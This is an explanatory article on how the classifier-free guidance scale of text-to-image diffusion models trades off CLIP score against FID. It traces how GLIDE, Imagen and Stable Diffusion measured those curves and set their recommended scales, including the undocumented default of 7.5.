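# Choosing the classifier-free guidance scale from CLIP score and FID curves

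## What the guidance scale does, and what CLIP score and FID measure

Text-to-image diffusion models generate images from a written prompt. Most have a setting, the guidance scale, that controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. At a low scale, images for the same prompt vary a good deal and often miss part of it. At a high scale, they follow the prompt closely but start to look alike, and their colours become unnaturally strong. The setting is part of classifier-free guidance (CFG), a sampling method described in Ho and Salimans's *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022). It acts only during generation, so users can change it without retraining the model, and the model's makers have to recommend a value.

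Since GLIDE, OpenAI's text-to-image model of December 2021, developers have often reported their choice of guidance scale using two automatic measurements. CLIP score estimates how well each image matches its prompt. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) estimates how far a whole set of generated images lies from a set of real photographs. The developers generate images for the same prompts at a series of scales, score each set on both measures and draw a line through the points. The line mostly shows CLIP score improving and FID worsening as the scale increases.

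### From noise to image

To train a diffusion model, a program mixes random noise of a randomly chosen strength into a real image and has a neural network estimate the noise. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* (Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021) describes the error to minimise as the mean squared difference between the true noise and the estimate.

Generation runs the other way, starting from pure noise. In each round, the sampler uses the network to estimate the noise in the picture, then subtracts part of that estimate, which leaves the picture slightly cleaner. It repeats this until no noise remains. Dhariwal and Nichol used 250 rounds for most of their pictures on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs sorted into categories, and got respectable results with 25.

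A text-to-image network receives the caption along with the noisy image, so its estimate depends on the text. Guidance also needs a second estimate, made without the caption. Ho and Salimans trained one network to produce both by replacing the condition with a blank in a random fraction of the training examples. Their experiments used ImageNet's category labels instead of captions. Blanking 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, while blanking 50% gave a worse trade-off throughout, so the unconditional task seems to need only a small share of the network's capacity. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021) applied the method to text in *GLIDE*. After the main training run, they trained their model a little further with 20% of the captions replaced by empty sequences.

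### The formula and its two conventions

At every step the sampler now runs the network twice, once with the prompt and once without, and combines the two estimates:

guided = unconditional + w × (conditional − unconditional)

Here w is the guidance scale. The bracket holds the difference that the prompt makes, and w multiplies it.

Suppose that for one pixel, at one step, the network estimates the noise at 0.20 without the prompt and 0.30 with it. The prompt raises the estimate by 0.10.

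- At w = 1 the guided value is 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.30, which is just the conditional estimate. There is no guidance.
- At w = 3 it is 0.20 + 0.30 = 0.50.
- At w = 7.5 it is 0.20 + 0.75 = 0.95.

The network never produced a value near 0.95. When w is above 1, the formula extrapolates past the conditional estimate, away from the unconditional one. The next step extrapolates again, starting from an image that the previous extrapolation has already altered. Guidance also adds computing time because each step needs a second pass through the network.

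Papers use two numbering conventions for the same guidance operation. Ho and Salimans write the guided estimate as (1 + w) × conditional − w × unconditional, so w = 0 means no guidance. In GLIDE, Imagen and Stable Diffusion, no guidance is w = 1, so Ho and Salimans's w = 3.0 is a guidance scale of 4 in Stable Diffusion. The difference is trivial at 7.5 but large near the bottom of the range, where 0.3 in their convention is the same setting as 1.3 in the other. From here on, w = 1 always means no guidance, and values from papers that use Ho and Salimans's convention are given with 1 added.

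### Guidance as a sharpened density

There is a standard account of what the extrapolation does to the pictures as a population. Up to a negative factor, the network's noise estimate is the gradient of the log of a probability density: reversed, it points towards images that are more probable. Rearranged, the guidance formula reads w × conditional + (1 − w) × unconditional, and a weighted sum of log-gradients is the log-gradient of a product of powers. So guidance looks like sampling from a density proportional to

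p(x|c)^w × p(x)^(1−w)

where p(x|c) is the density of images x given the prompt c, and p(x) is the density of images in general. *Improving Classifier-Free Guidance in Masked Diffusion* (2025) defines guidance in just this form, with w = 1 giving back the conditional distribution and w = 0 the unconditional one. An equivalent version, which *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) uses, is p(x|c) × (p(x|c)/p(x))^(w−1). It is perhaps the easier one to think with. The starting point is the unguided distribution, and each image then gains or loses weight according to how much more probable the prompt makes it. By Bayes' rule that ratio is proportional to p(c|x), the probability of the prompt given the image, so the images that gain are those from which one could most easily guess the prompt.

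The sharpened density is an idealisation of what samplers produce. *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) solves a simple case exactly, in which each "image" is a single number. Images in general follow a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 2, and images for the prompt follow one with mean 0 and variance 1. The sharpened density then has variance 2/(w + 1). The paper also derives the variance that two common samplers actually produce. It is (2 − 2^(2−2w))/(2w − 1) for DDPM, which adds a little fresh noise at each step, and 2^(1−w) for DDIM, which adds none.

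| Guidance scale w | Variance of the sharpened density | Variance with DDPM | Variance with DDIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| 7.5 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Without guidance, both samplers agree with the formula. With guidance, both give a narrower spread than the formula predicts, and at a scale of 7.5 DDIM has almost no spread left. This happens because the sampler needs the right gradient at every noise level, which means raising the two densities to powers and then adding noise. The guidance formula adds noise first and then raises them to powers, which gives a different result. In a second example, with two well-separated clusters of images, the sharpened density is almost the same as the unguided one, yet both samplers shift the mean of the target cluster, and DDIM also makes the cluster lopsided.

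Bradley and Nakkiran also found that, in the limit of very small steps, DDPM with guidance amounts to alternating an ordinary unguided denoising step with a noisy uphill step on the sharpened density for that noise level. The sharpened density has the exponent 2w − 1 in place of w, so at a guidance scale of 7.5 the exponent is 14.

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived the missing correction for deterministic samplers such as DDIM. The sharpened density has to be multiplied by

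exp(−½ × w(w − 1) × D(x))

where D(x) adds up, along the path between the noise and the image x, the squared gap between the conditional and unconditional gradients, each moment weighted by the rate at which noise enters there. The factor w(w − 1) is zero at w = 0 and w = 1, so the correction disappears exactly where there is nothing to correct. Above 1 it takes weight away from images whose paths ran through regions where the two predictions disagreed strongly. In the bell-curve example the disagreement grows with distance from the centre, which fits DDIM's narrow spread. The sharpened density therefore seems a decent guide to the direction in which guidance pushes, and a poor one to how far.

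### CLIP score

CLIP is a model with two networks, one that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) and one that turns a text into a vector in the same space, so that the two can be compared. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it at OpenAI on 400 million pairs of images and accompanying texts from the internet (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). Training raised the cosine similarity between the two vectors of each true pair and lowered it for false pairs. Each batch held 32,768 true pairs, whose images and texts could be mismatched to form about a billion false ones. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

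CLIP score applies the trained model as a yardstick. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, define it for an image vector v and a text vector c as

CLIP score = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

and average it over all the pairs in a set. The 2.5 is cosmetic. Hessel and colleagues never met a negative cosine and generally saw values between about 0 and 0.4, so they stretched the range towards 1. Others scale it differently: Hugging Face's *Evaluating Diffusion Models*, a guide for users of its software library, arrives at 35.7 for six Stable Diffusion images, which is the cosine times 100. A cosine of 0.30 can thus appear in print as 0.30, 0.75 or 30. The choice of CLIP model moves the number too.

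Hessel and colleagues designed CLIP score to judge captions for a given photograph, but text-to-image researchers use it to judge images for a given prompt. Hessel and colleagues tested how often the score agreed with the majority of human raters when comparing two captions. When people had written both captions and one was wrong for the picture, the score agreed 99.3% of the time. When both were correct, agreement fell to 56.5%, compared with 50% for chance, and several older metrics that compare a caption's words with reference captions did better (60% to 65%). The test used captions rather than generated images, so it applies to text-to-image work only by analogy. Still, it suggests that CLIP score is good at detecting an image that doesn't match its prompt but of little use for predicting which of two adequate images people would prefer. Gains in CLIP score between two high guidance scales,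 where most images may already match their prompts, are therefore weaker evidence than gains near the bottom of the range.

### FID

Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017), in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*, introduced FID to compare a model's whole output with real data. The program passes every real image through Inception-v3, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, and records the activations of its last pooling layer, a vector of features that summarises the image's content. It does the same for 50,000 generated images. It then computes the mean and the covariance matrix of each cloud of vectors, treats each cloud as a multidimensional bell curve, and takes the distance between the two:

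FID = ‖m − m′‖² + Tr(C + C′ − 2(CC′)^½)

Here m and C are the mean and covariance for the generated images, m′ and C′ are the mean and covariance for the real images, and Tr sums the diagonal of a matrix. A lower FID is better, and an FID of 0 means the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

With a single feature, the FID formula reduces to (m − m′)² + (s − s′)², where m and m′ are the means and s and s′ are the standard deviations. If the means match but the standard deviation is 1 for the real images and 0.5 for the generated ones, the FID is 0.25. It is also 0.25 if the standard deviations match but the means differ by 0.5. So you can't tell from the FID alone whether the generated images have too little variety or their content has drifted.

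To test FID, Heusel and colleagues gradually damaged photographs of faces with noise, blur, black rectangles, swirls and foreign images. FID rose steadily as each kind of damage increased. This is evidence that FID detects gross defects, but it doesn't establish that Inception features, which come from a classifier of ImageNet categories, suit the output of text-to-image models. Hugging Face advises against relying on these features for models trained on large collections of captioned images.

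The FID formula doesn't include the prompts, so randomly shuffling the generated images among them leaves FID unchanged but sharply lowers the CLIP score. CLIP score is an average over separate image-prompt pairs and doesn't compare generated images with real photographs or with each other. A model that returned the same image a thousand times for a prompt would therefore get the same CLIP score as if it had returned that image once.

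### Precision and recall

Precision and recall measure image quality and diversity separately, whereas FID combines them into one number. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones. A model that repeatedly produces the same few flawless images has high precision and low recall.

"Among" needs a definition, and Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*, supply one. They convert equal numbers of real and generated images, normally 50,000 of each, into feature vectors with another classifier, VGG-16. Around each real vector they draw a sphere that just reaches its third-nearest real neighbour. A generated image counts towards precision if its vector lies inside at least one of these spheres:

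‖g − r‖ ≤ ‖r − r₃‖ for at least one real image r

where g is the generated image's vector and r₃ the third-nearest real neighbour of r. For recall they swap the roles, draw the spheres around the generated vectors, and count the real images inside.

Their tests with StyleGAN, a generator of faces, found almost the same FID for two setups. One made good faces with somewhat limited variety, and the other made varied faces, nearly all of them visibly broken. Among several versions of the network, those with high recall had better FID than those with high precision. Guidance gives up variety to get cleaner and more recognisable images, so a developer who follows FID alone will tend to stop raising the guidance scale early.

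### The COCO captions

The data used to compute CLIP score and FID for text-to-image models has mostly come from COCO (Common Objects in Context), a collection of photographs from Flickr. Its creators searched for pairs of 80 kinds of object and for various types of scene, to get pictures of several things in their natural surroundings. For *Microsoft COCO Captions*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2015) paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to write five independent captions for each image. COCO has 82,783 training images and 40,504 validation images.

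A guidance sweep uses the COCO captions as prompts and the photographs as the real images that FID requires. Chen and colleagues told the caption writers to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, to leave out unimportant details and not to give people proper names. One caption describes a large bus sitting next to a very tall building. People who use image generators also ask for named styles, invented creatures and portraits, and a sweep on COCO provides almost no evidence about the best scale for those.

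### Why the two measures want different scales

Dhariwal and Nichol had already measured how FID changes with guidance scale for an older method, classifier guidance, which steers the sampler with a separately trained image classifier. Its scale starts at 0 for no guidance and is not interchangeable with w. On ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels, with a model that already received the category label, increasing the scale from 0 to 1 raised precision from 0.69 to 0.82, lowered recall from 0.63 to 0.52, and improved FID from 10.94 to 4.59. At a scale of 10, precision reached 0.88, but recall fell to 0.32 and FID rose to 9.11. A little guidance improves FID because it removes enough malformed pictures to outweigh the loss of variety, but with too much guidance the loss of variety outweighs that benefit.

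Ho and Salimans drew the first such curve for classifier-free guidance. With category labels there are no prompts to compute a CLIP score from, so they plotted FID against Inception Score, another measure that rewards recognisable content. It comes from a classifier's probabilities for the categories:

Inception Score = exp(average over images of Σ p(y|x) × log(p(y|x)/p(y)))

where p(y|x) is the probability of category y for image x, p(y) is the average of that probability over all the images, and the sum runs over the categories. The score is high when the classifier is sure about each image and the images together cover many categories. Variety within a category adds nothing to it, and neither do real photographs, which play no part in the calculation.

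Two models, one for 64 × 64 pixel images and one for 128 × 128, each generated 50,000 images at every tested scale from 1 to 5. The figures below are for the 64 × 64 model trained with 10% of labels blanked and the 128 × 128 model run with 256 sampling steps.

| Guidance scale w | FID, 64 × 64 | Inception Score, 64 × 64 | FID, 128 × 128 | Inception Score, 128 × 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (none) | 1.80 | 53.7 | 7.27 | 82.5 |
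| 1.1 | 1.55 | 66.1 | 4.53 | 106.1 |
| 1.3 | 3.03 | 92.8 | 2.43 | 158.5 |
| 1.5 | 5.74 | 119.3 | 2.98 | 208.0 |
| 2.0 | 12.60 | 170.1 | 7.86 | 298.0 |
| 3.0 | 21.03 | 225.5 | 15.93 | 377.4 |
| 4.0 | 24.83 | 250.4 | 19.77 | 407.4 |
| 5.0 | 26.22 | 260.2 | 21.53 | 421.0 |

FID is best at w = 1.1 for one model and w = 1.3 for the other, both barely above the no-guidance setting. Inception Score is still rising at w = 5, where the sweep ends. The tables show FID increasing, and so worsening, between the two extremes, although the accompanying text describes it as "monotonically decreasing". At w = 2, the larger model has a slightly worse FID than with no guidance, but its Inception Score has more than tripled.

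Two models that the same researchers trained on the same dataset with the same method had their best FID at different guidance scales. The models differed in both resolution and length of training, so the table doesn't show which of these moved the optimum, but the difference is a reason not to reuse one model's scale for another.

Text-to-image developers later used CLIP score in place of the Inception Score used here. Neither score falls when the images for a single prompt or class become more alike. For the larger ImageNet model, every scale below 1.3 gives a worse Inception Score and a worse FID than 1.3 does, so the curve rules those scales out. From 1.3 to 5, each increase in scale improves Inception Score but worsens FID, so no scale in that range beats another on both.

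## How GLIDE, Imagen and Stable Diffusion drew the curve and set their scales

Anyone who releases a text-to-image model still has to pick one scale from such a range, at least for the images in the announcement. OpenAI picked one for GLIDE in December 2021, Google for Imagen in May 2022, and the makers of Stable Diffusion that summer. All three groups plotted a trade-off curve of CLIP score against FID, but none of them seems to have used that curve to choose the scale it recommended or set as the default.

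### GLIDE: a sweep and a vote

GLIDE generates an image in two stages. A base model with 3.5 billion parameters produces a 64 × 64 pixel image, and a second diffusion model, the upsampler, with 1.5 billion parameters, enlarges it to 256 × 256. The base model received the extra training with blank captions, so the guidance scale applies to that stage.

For the sweep, Nichol and colleagues measured 30,000 images generated from COCO validation captions. They computed FID against the whole validation set, with each image cropped to a central square. For CLIP score, they used OpenAI's publicly released ViT-B/16 CLIP model and multiplied the cosine similarity by 100. They plotted FID against Inception Score, precision against recall, and CLIP score against FID. On each curve, raising the guidance scale improved one measure and worsened the other.

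GLIDE's FID was best at a guidance scale of 1.5, where its full-size images scored 12.24, the figure the paper uses to compare GLIDE with other systems. Nichol and colleagues also removed every photograph from the validation set that resembled one in GLIDE's training data. This shrank the set by 21% but raised the FID only to 12.89.

They then asked people. A rater saw two 256 × 256 pictures and chose either the more photorealistic one or the one that matched the caption better, depending on the question. If neither was clearly better, each got half a win. The researchers turned the votes into Elo scores, the rating system of chess, in which the gap between two scores gives an expected share of wins:

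share of wins for i over j = 1 / (1 + 10^((σⱼ − σᵢ)/400))

Here σᵢ and σⱼ are the two scores. Equal scores mean 50%, and a lead of 100 points means 64%. (The formula in the paper has the two scores the other way round, which would give the best rating to whatever lost most often. The published ratings only make sense with the usual order.)

In GLIDE's human evaluation of guidance scales, which used 1,000 comparisons for photorealism and 500 for caption match, raters preferred a scale of 3.0. FID was best at 1.5. Since w = 1 means no guidance, the raters' preferred scale was four times as far above that baseline as the scale with the best FID. Choosing by CLIP score alone would have led to the highest scale the developers tried.

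Nichol and colleagues repeated the vote with a smaller, 300-million-parameter version of GLIDE. This time raters slightly preferred a scale of 4.0 to 3.0. This is thin evidence that weaker models need more guidance, but as in the ImageNet sweeps, related models had different best scales.

Guidance also improved ratings more than model size did. It raised the small model's Elo score by 160 points for photorealism and 207 for caption match. Without guidance, the large model scored 108 points higher than the small one for photorealism and 109 higher for caption match, although it had more than ten times as many parameters. A poor choice of scale can therefore reduce quality as much as using a much smaller model.

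### CLIP guidance won on the curve and lost with raters

The GLIDE team had a second way of steering pictures towards a prompt, CLIP guidance, which online artists were already using in a rougher form. At every denoising step, the program works out how the CLIP similarity between the unfinished picture and the prompt would change if each pixel changed slightly. It then moves the picture in the direction that raises the similarity fastest:

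shifted mean = mean + s × variance × gradient of (f(x) · g(c))

The mean and variance describe the diffusion model's prediction for the next, slightly cleaner picture. f(x) is CLIP's vector for the current picture, g(c) is its vector for the prompt, and s is a separate scale that is not comparable with w. Ordinary CLIP models are not trained on half-denoised pictures, so Nichol and colleagues trained one on images with added noise.

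GLIDE compared classifier-free guidance with CLIP guidance over a range of guidance scales. On FID against Inception Score and on precision against recall, classifier-free guidance was Pareto-efficient or nearly so, meaning that CLIP guidance offered almost no setting that was at least as good on both measures and better on one. On CLIP score against FID, CLIP guidance did better. It could raise CLIP score much further, and a developer with only that curve would have chosen it.

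Raters then compared images from the two methods with each other and with unguided images. Each method used the scale raters had preferred for it, 3.0 for classifier-free guidance and 2.0 for CLIP guidance.

| Elo score for | Classifier-free guidance | CLIP guidance | No guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caption match | 110.9 | 29.3 | −106.2 |
| Photorealism | 82.7 | −73.2 | −88.6 |

By the Elo formula, classifier-free guidance should beat CLIP guidance in about 71% of comparisons on photorealism and 62% on caption match. The caption-match result is the bigger problem for CLIP score, because caption match is what CLIP score is supposed to measure. CLIP guidance should still beat unguided images about 69% of the time on caption match, but only 52% of the time on photorealism.

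### Were the pictures adversarial examples?

Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was finding adversarial examples for the CLIP model that did the scoring, meaning images with patterns that raise the model's score without looking more like the prompt to a person. They ran the vote to check this, and it came out as they had predicted. The vote establishes that CLIP score ranked the two methods wrongly, but not that adversarial examples were the reason.

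The explanation is less obvious than it sounds because the CLIP model that supplied the gradients was not the one that computed the scores. The guiding model was a larger network (ViT-L), trained on noisy 64 × 64 images from an even mix of CLIP's original data and the data for DALL-E, OpenAI's earlier text-to-image system, while the scoring model was the public ViT-B/16. For the explanation to hold, a pattern that fooled the guiding network would also have to fool the scoring network. This is quite possible because the two networks had the same kind of training and much of the same data, but nobody tested it here.

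A less dramatic possibility is that CLIP models in general may give high scores to some kinds of picture that people dislike, such as one crammed with small hints of every object in the caption. This would be a shared bias about content, so no fine pattern would have to carry over from one network to the other. Blurring the pictures slightly before scoring them might help distinguish the two explanations, since blurring often removes fine adversarial patterns but should not remove a preference for certain content.

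The caption votes suggest that CLIP guidance's higher CLIP score was partly real and partly spurious. CLIP guidance beat no guidance by a wide margin, so part of the increase reflected something people could see. But it lost to a method with lower CLIP scores, so another part must have been spurious. The comparison is a little loose, because the curves came from 64 × 64 images, while raters saw enlarged ones at only one scale per method.

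This is less of a concern when a developer only uses CLIP score to choose a guidance scale. CLIP guidance can adjust all 12,288 numbers in a 64 × 64 colour image at every step, always in the direction that raises the similarity fastest, and GLIDE's evaluations used 250 steps. The developer only picks the best-scoring option from a grid of, say, 13 scales. The diffusion model generates the images without any gradient from the scorer, so this choice can't create a pattern that the sampler would not have produced anyway.

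Reranking means generating many pictures for a prompt and keeping the one with the highest CLIP score. DALL-E depended on it. In the GLIDE paper, Nichol and colleagues kept the best of 256 DALL-E samples for each COCO caption. They also had raters compare GLIDE with DALL-E, with and without reranking, at two temperatures (the setting for how randomly DALL-E samples).

| DALL-E setting | Raters preferring GLIDE, photorealism | Raters preferring GLIDE, caption match |
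|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.0, no reranking | 91% | 83% |
| Temperature 1.0, reranked | 89% | 71% |
| Temperature 0.85, no reranking | 84% | 80% |
| Temperature 0.85, reranked | 87% | 69% |

Reranking cut GLIDE's lead on caption match by 11 or 12 points but barely affected photorealism. So when CLIP only selects among finished images, even hundreds of them, it does seem to pick ones that match the prompt better.

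Choosing the guidance scale by CLIP score goes wrong in a simpler way, without any adversarial pattern. The score leaves out most of what high scales damage, so it keeps rising with the scale, and maximising it selects the highest scale tested, however high that is.

### Imagen: curves for comparing models

*Photorealistic Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Deep Language Understanding* (Saharia, Chan et al., 2022) introduced Imagen, which uses three diffusion models. A base model with 2 billion parameters makes a 64 × 64 image, and two upsamplers enlarge it, first to 256 × 256 and then to 1024 × 1024. All three models use classifier-free guidance, so Imagen has three guidance scales. T5-XXL, a language model that Google had trained on text alone and the Imagen team left unchanged, encodes the prompt for all three.

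The paper presents most of its design experiments as trade-off curves. For the base model, the team generated images at guidance scales of 1, 1.25, 1.5, 1.75, 2, and every whole number from 3 to 10. Five of these 13 scales are at or below 2, where FID usually has its minimum. The curves use FID from 10,000 images, whereas the headline result uses 30,000.

These curves were meant for comparing models, which is often inconclusive when each model is measured at only one scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A has a CLIP score of 0.28 and an FID of 12, while model B, at the same guidance scale, has 0.29 and 15. B's images match the prompts better, but A's look more like real photographs. If B reaches 0.28 with an FID of 10 at a lower scale, then B is better in that region, and A's apparent advantage came from the choice of scale. Plotting both full curves together makes this visible.

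Saharia and colleagues found that enlarging the text encoder, the network that turns the prompt into numbers, improved the curve more than enlarging the image network did. They also found that letting the image network attend to every word's vector worked noticeably better than giving it one averaged vector. Dynamic thresholding, their new method for limiting extreme pixel values, raised CLIP scores at similar or better FID over a wide range of guidance scales.

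None of these findings required choosing a guidance scale, so a curve that covered a range of scales was a good way to reach them.

### Imagen's two scales for one FID

Imagen's main result was an FID of 7.27 on COCO, a record at the time. To get it, Saharia and colleagues set the guidance scale to 1.35 in the base model and to 8.0 in the upsampler to 256 × 256. The value 1.35 is not among the 13 scales on the base-model curves, so they presumably searched low scales more finely for this result.

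Imagen's two stages respond so differently to guidance that a single guidance scale for the whole model would mean very little. In a separate sweep of the upsampler at scales of 1, 3, 5, 7, 8, 10, 12, 15 and 18, FID improved considerably up to somewhere between 7 and 10. The paper doesn't explain the difference between the stages. A likely reason is that the small image already fixes the scene's contents and layout, so strong guidance during upsampling has little variety left to remove.

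Imagen's base scale of 1.35 is even lower than the 1.5 that gave GLIDE its best FID. Yet in an appendix Saharia and colleagues write that Imagen uses "relatively large guidance weights for all three diffusion models", and that this gave a good balance of quality and alignment. Both statements can be true only if the base model ran at one scale for the FID table and at a higher one for the pictures. They never give the higher scale, but their pictures comparing thresholding methods use a scale of 5 in both the base model and the upsampler. This suggests a rough range for the higher scale but doesn't establish its value.

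The upsampler has another setting for which the best FID and the best pictures came from different values. It can add noise to the small picture before enlarging it, which gives it more freedom to generate new detail. FID was best without added noise at every guidance scale, but the researchers generally used noise levels of 0.1 to 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 1, for their best samples.

Raters also judged Imagen's pictures for 200 COCO captions. They chose Imagen's picture over the real photograph as the more photorealistic 39.5% of the time, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart. Imagen scored 91.4 out of 100 on whether the caption described the picture, and the real photographs scored 91.9. The paper doesn't state which guidance scales produced these pictures, so it isn't clear whether the ratings and the FID of 7.27 describe the same setting.

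### Two text encoders that the curve could not separate

The curves and the raters' judgments led to different conclusions about one design choice, the text encoder. Saharia and colleagues trained the base model with several encoders, including T5-XXL and the text encoder from CLIP (ViT-L/14). With small image networks of 300 million parameters, these two encoders gave about equally good trade-off curves on COCO.

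The Imagen team wrote a harder test called DrawBench, a set of 200 prompts in 11 categories. The prompts include particular numbers of objects, unusual colours, positions, lettering and odd scenes such as a horse riding an astronaut. The 300-million-parameter models did poorly on it, so the team trained a new pair with a billion parameters each. In each category, 25 raters compared sets of eight pictures from each model and either picked the better set or said they were indifferent. On prompt alignment, they preferred the T5 model to the CLIP model in all 11 categories.

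The curves probably didn't show this because the COCO captions were too easy. Raters judged that Imagen's images matched those captions almost as well as the real photographs did, which leaves little room for a better encoder to improve the match. Saharia and colleagues also note that CLIP is bad at counting, so drawing the right number of dogs may not raise a model's CLIP score. The score could also be slightly biased towards a model that uses CLIP as its text encoder, though the paper doesn't examine this.

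The comparison is confounded because the image network sizes, prompts and judges all differed. The T5 encoder's advantage might appear only with a larger image network, and there is no COCO curve for the billion-parameter pair to test this. The team also didn't screen the DrawBench raters for carelessness, although it had screened the COCO votes. That matters less, because careless answers would obscure a difference and would be very unlikely to produce the same winner 11 times.

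This is a reason to distrust small differences on a COCO curve when choosing a guidance scale. The curve did not show a difference between two models that raters noticed in every category, so it could also fail to show one between guidance scales of 5 and 7, particularly for prompts that are more demanding than COCO captions.

### Stable Diffusion's predecessor: measured at 1.5, pictured at 10

Stable Diffusion grew out of *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). Their method runs the diffusion process on a compressed version of the picture and decompresses the result at the end, which saves a great deal of computing. Their text-to-image model had 1.45 billion parameters and was trained on LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned images.

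On COCO, a guidance scale of 1.5 lowered this model's FID from 23.31 to 12.63 and raised its Inception Score from 20.0 to 30.3, compared with no guidance. That is a large gain from a small amount of guidance, and it put the model about level with GLIDE, which Rombach and colleagues list at 6 billion parameters. They report no other guided scale for COCO, so their results don't show that 1.5 was the best one. They also give no CLIP scores, so there is no trade-off curve.

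The same paper uses a scale of 10.0 for its sample images from text prompts, including prompts written by users. It reports no FID for that setting.

Their ImageNet model, which takes category labels instead of text, has the same gap. Its FID was 10.56 without guidance, 3.95 at a scale of 1.25 and 3.60 at 1.5. Across these settings, precision rose from 0.71 to 0.81 to 0.87, while recall fell from 0.62 to 0.55 to 0.48. FID was still improving at the highest scale they tabulated, so the minimum may lie above 1.5. The random samples in the appendix use scales of 3.0 and 5.0.

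### Stable Diffusion and the unexplained 7.5

In 2022 members of the same group, known as CompVis, released Stable Diffusion, which applied the same principle on a larger scale. The main record of its evaluation is CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, by Robin Rombach and Patrick Esser. They tested versions v1-1 to v1-4 at guidance scales of 1.5, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, using 10,000 random captions from the COCO 2017 validation set as prompts. They generated the images at 512 × 512 pixels with 50 steps of the PLMS sampler.

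As with Imagen, the aim was to compare models. The card presents the results as evidence of the "relative improvements of the checkpoints", which are versions of the network saved during training. A note below the plot reads "Not optimized for FID scores". The choice of scales is consistent with this, since it includes no unguided point and only two scales below 3, and so would locate the best FID only roughly.

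The example code in the model card sets the guidance scale to 7.5. The project's instructions, in a copy on Hugging Face, also list 7.5 as the sampling script's default, again with PLMS and 50 steps. Millions of pictures have since been made with this value, but there seems to be no documented reason for it. Neither the model card nor the line in the instructions that states the default gives one, and the value doesn't appear in the latent diffusion paper.

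In a blog post about the guidance scale, McCormick (2023) tried to find out where Stable Diffusion's value of 7.5 came from, but could trace it only to the default in the CompVis code. Guidance acts only during generation, so the post is wrong to assume that the developers trained the model with a particular scale, for which it takes 7.5 as the best guess. The closest equivalent in training was that CompVis left out the text in 10% of the examples for v1-3 and v1-4. McCormick also notes that one widely used interface allows scales up to 30.

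The sweep can't have produced 7.5 directly, because 7.5 is not one of its eight scales. Choosing the scale with the best FID or CLIP score isn't likely to have led there either. If Stable Diffusion resembles the other models, FID would be best near the lowest scale, while CLIP score would tend to be highest at 8, the top of the sweep. The most natural guess is that the developers looked at pictures and chose a value they liked. There is nothing wrong with that, but a number chosen by eye for one model and one taste has less authority than its wide use suggests.

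The instructions for Stable Diffusion 2, in a copy on the code-hosting site GitLink, add that some of the new models "can be sampled with higher guidance scales". They describe this as something found "empirically" but give no evidence for it.

### When the model and the score both come from CLIP

The latent diffusion paper's text model and GLIDE both had text encoders trained along with the rest of the network. For Stable Diffusion, the developers switched to the pretrained text encoder from CLIP ViT-L/14 and kept it frozen. CompVis credits the Imagen paper with the idea of using a fixed, pretrained encoder. That paper did recommend such encoders, but its raters preferred T5 to this same CLIP model.

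This choice affects the trade-off curve because CLIP's text network is used both to encode the prompt for the diffusion model and to score how well the image matches it. If the network barely distinguishes a red cube on a blue sphere from a blue cube on a red sphere, the diffusion model gets little information about which to draw, and the score hardly falls when the image is wrong. Stable Diffusion's model card lists this kind of prompt as a weakness, with almost the same example, but a CLIP score would be a poor way to detect it.

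The overlap is only partial. The diffusion model receives a separate vector for every word or word fragment, whereas CLIP score uses one vector for the whole prompt, so the model may well have information that the score lacks. The diffusion model also generates the picture without CLIP's image encoder. The card doesn't specify which CLIP model produced its scores, and if it wasn't ViT-L/14, the two text networks would be related but not identical.

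It is also uncertain whether any of this affects the best guidance scale. A shared encoder might raise the CLIP score by about the same amount at every scale, which would shift the curve sideways without changing its shape. It would still make comparisons between Stable Diffusion and a model with another encoder unreliable. Imagen's experiment is the closest to a test of this. Its CLIP-based model did as well on the curve as the model it was compared with, but raters judged its images to be worse.

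### One scale for the table, another for the pictures

Put side by side, the scales show the same split in each paper.

| Model | Headline FID | Guidance scale behind it | Guidance scale for pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLIDE | 12.24 (COCO) | 1.5 | 3.0 |
| Imagen | 7.27 (COCO) | 1.35 in the base model, 8.0 in the upsampler | "relatively large" in all three models, no figure given |
| Latent diffusion, text model | 12.63 (COCO) | 1.5 | 10.0 |
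| Latent diffusion, ImageNet model | 3.60 (ImageNet) | 1.5 | 3.0 and 5.0 |
| Stable Diffusion v1 | none | none | 7.5 in the example code |

The number of sampling steps sometimes changed along with the guidance scale. Nichol and colleagues used 250 steps in GLIDE's base model for the evaluations, because it improved FID slightly, and 150 for the pictures in the paper. Rombach and colleagues used 250 steps for the COCO figures and 200 for the samples at scale 10.

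The split arises because FID tables rank systems against each other, and a developer who reported FID at the scale people prefer would look worse than competitors who reported their best value. The captions and tables do give the scales behind the FID figures, but the headline FID is measured on images that hardly anyone sees. The latent diffusion model's FID at a scale of 10 could be far worse than 12.63, judging by how steeply FID climbed in Ho and Salimans's ImageNet sweeps.

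The published scales rest on very different amounts of evidence. GLIDE's 3.0 came from a human vote with a stated method. Imagen's larger scales came from a judgement about quality and alignment that the paper doesn't quantify, and Stable Diffusion's 7.5 has no stated basis. The scale chosen in GLIDE's vote lay between the scale with the best FID and the high scales with the best CLIP scores, but one vote on one model doesn't show that this holds generally.

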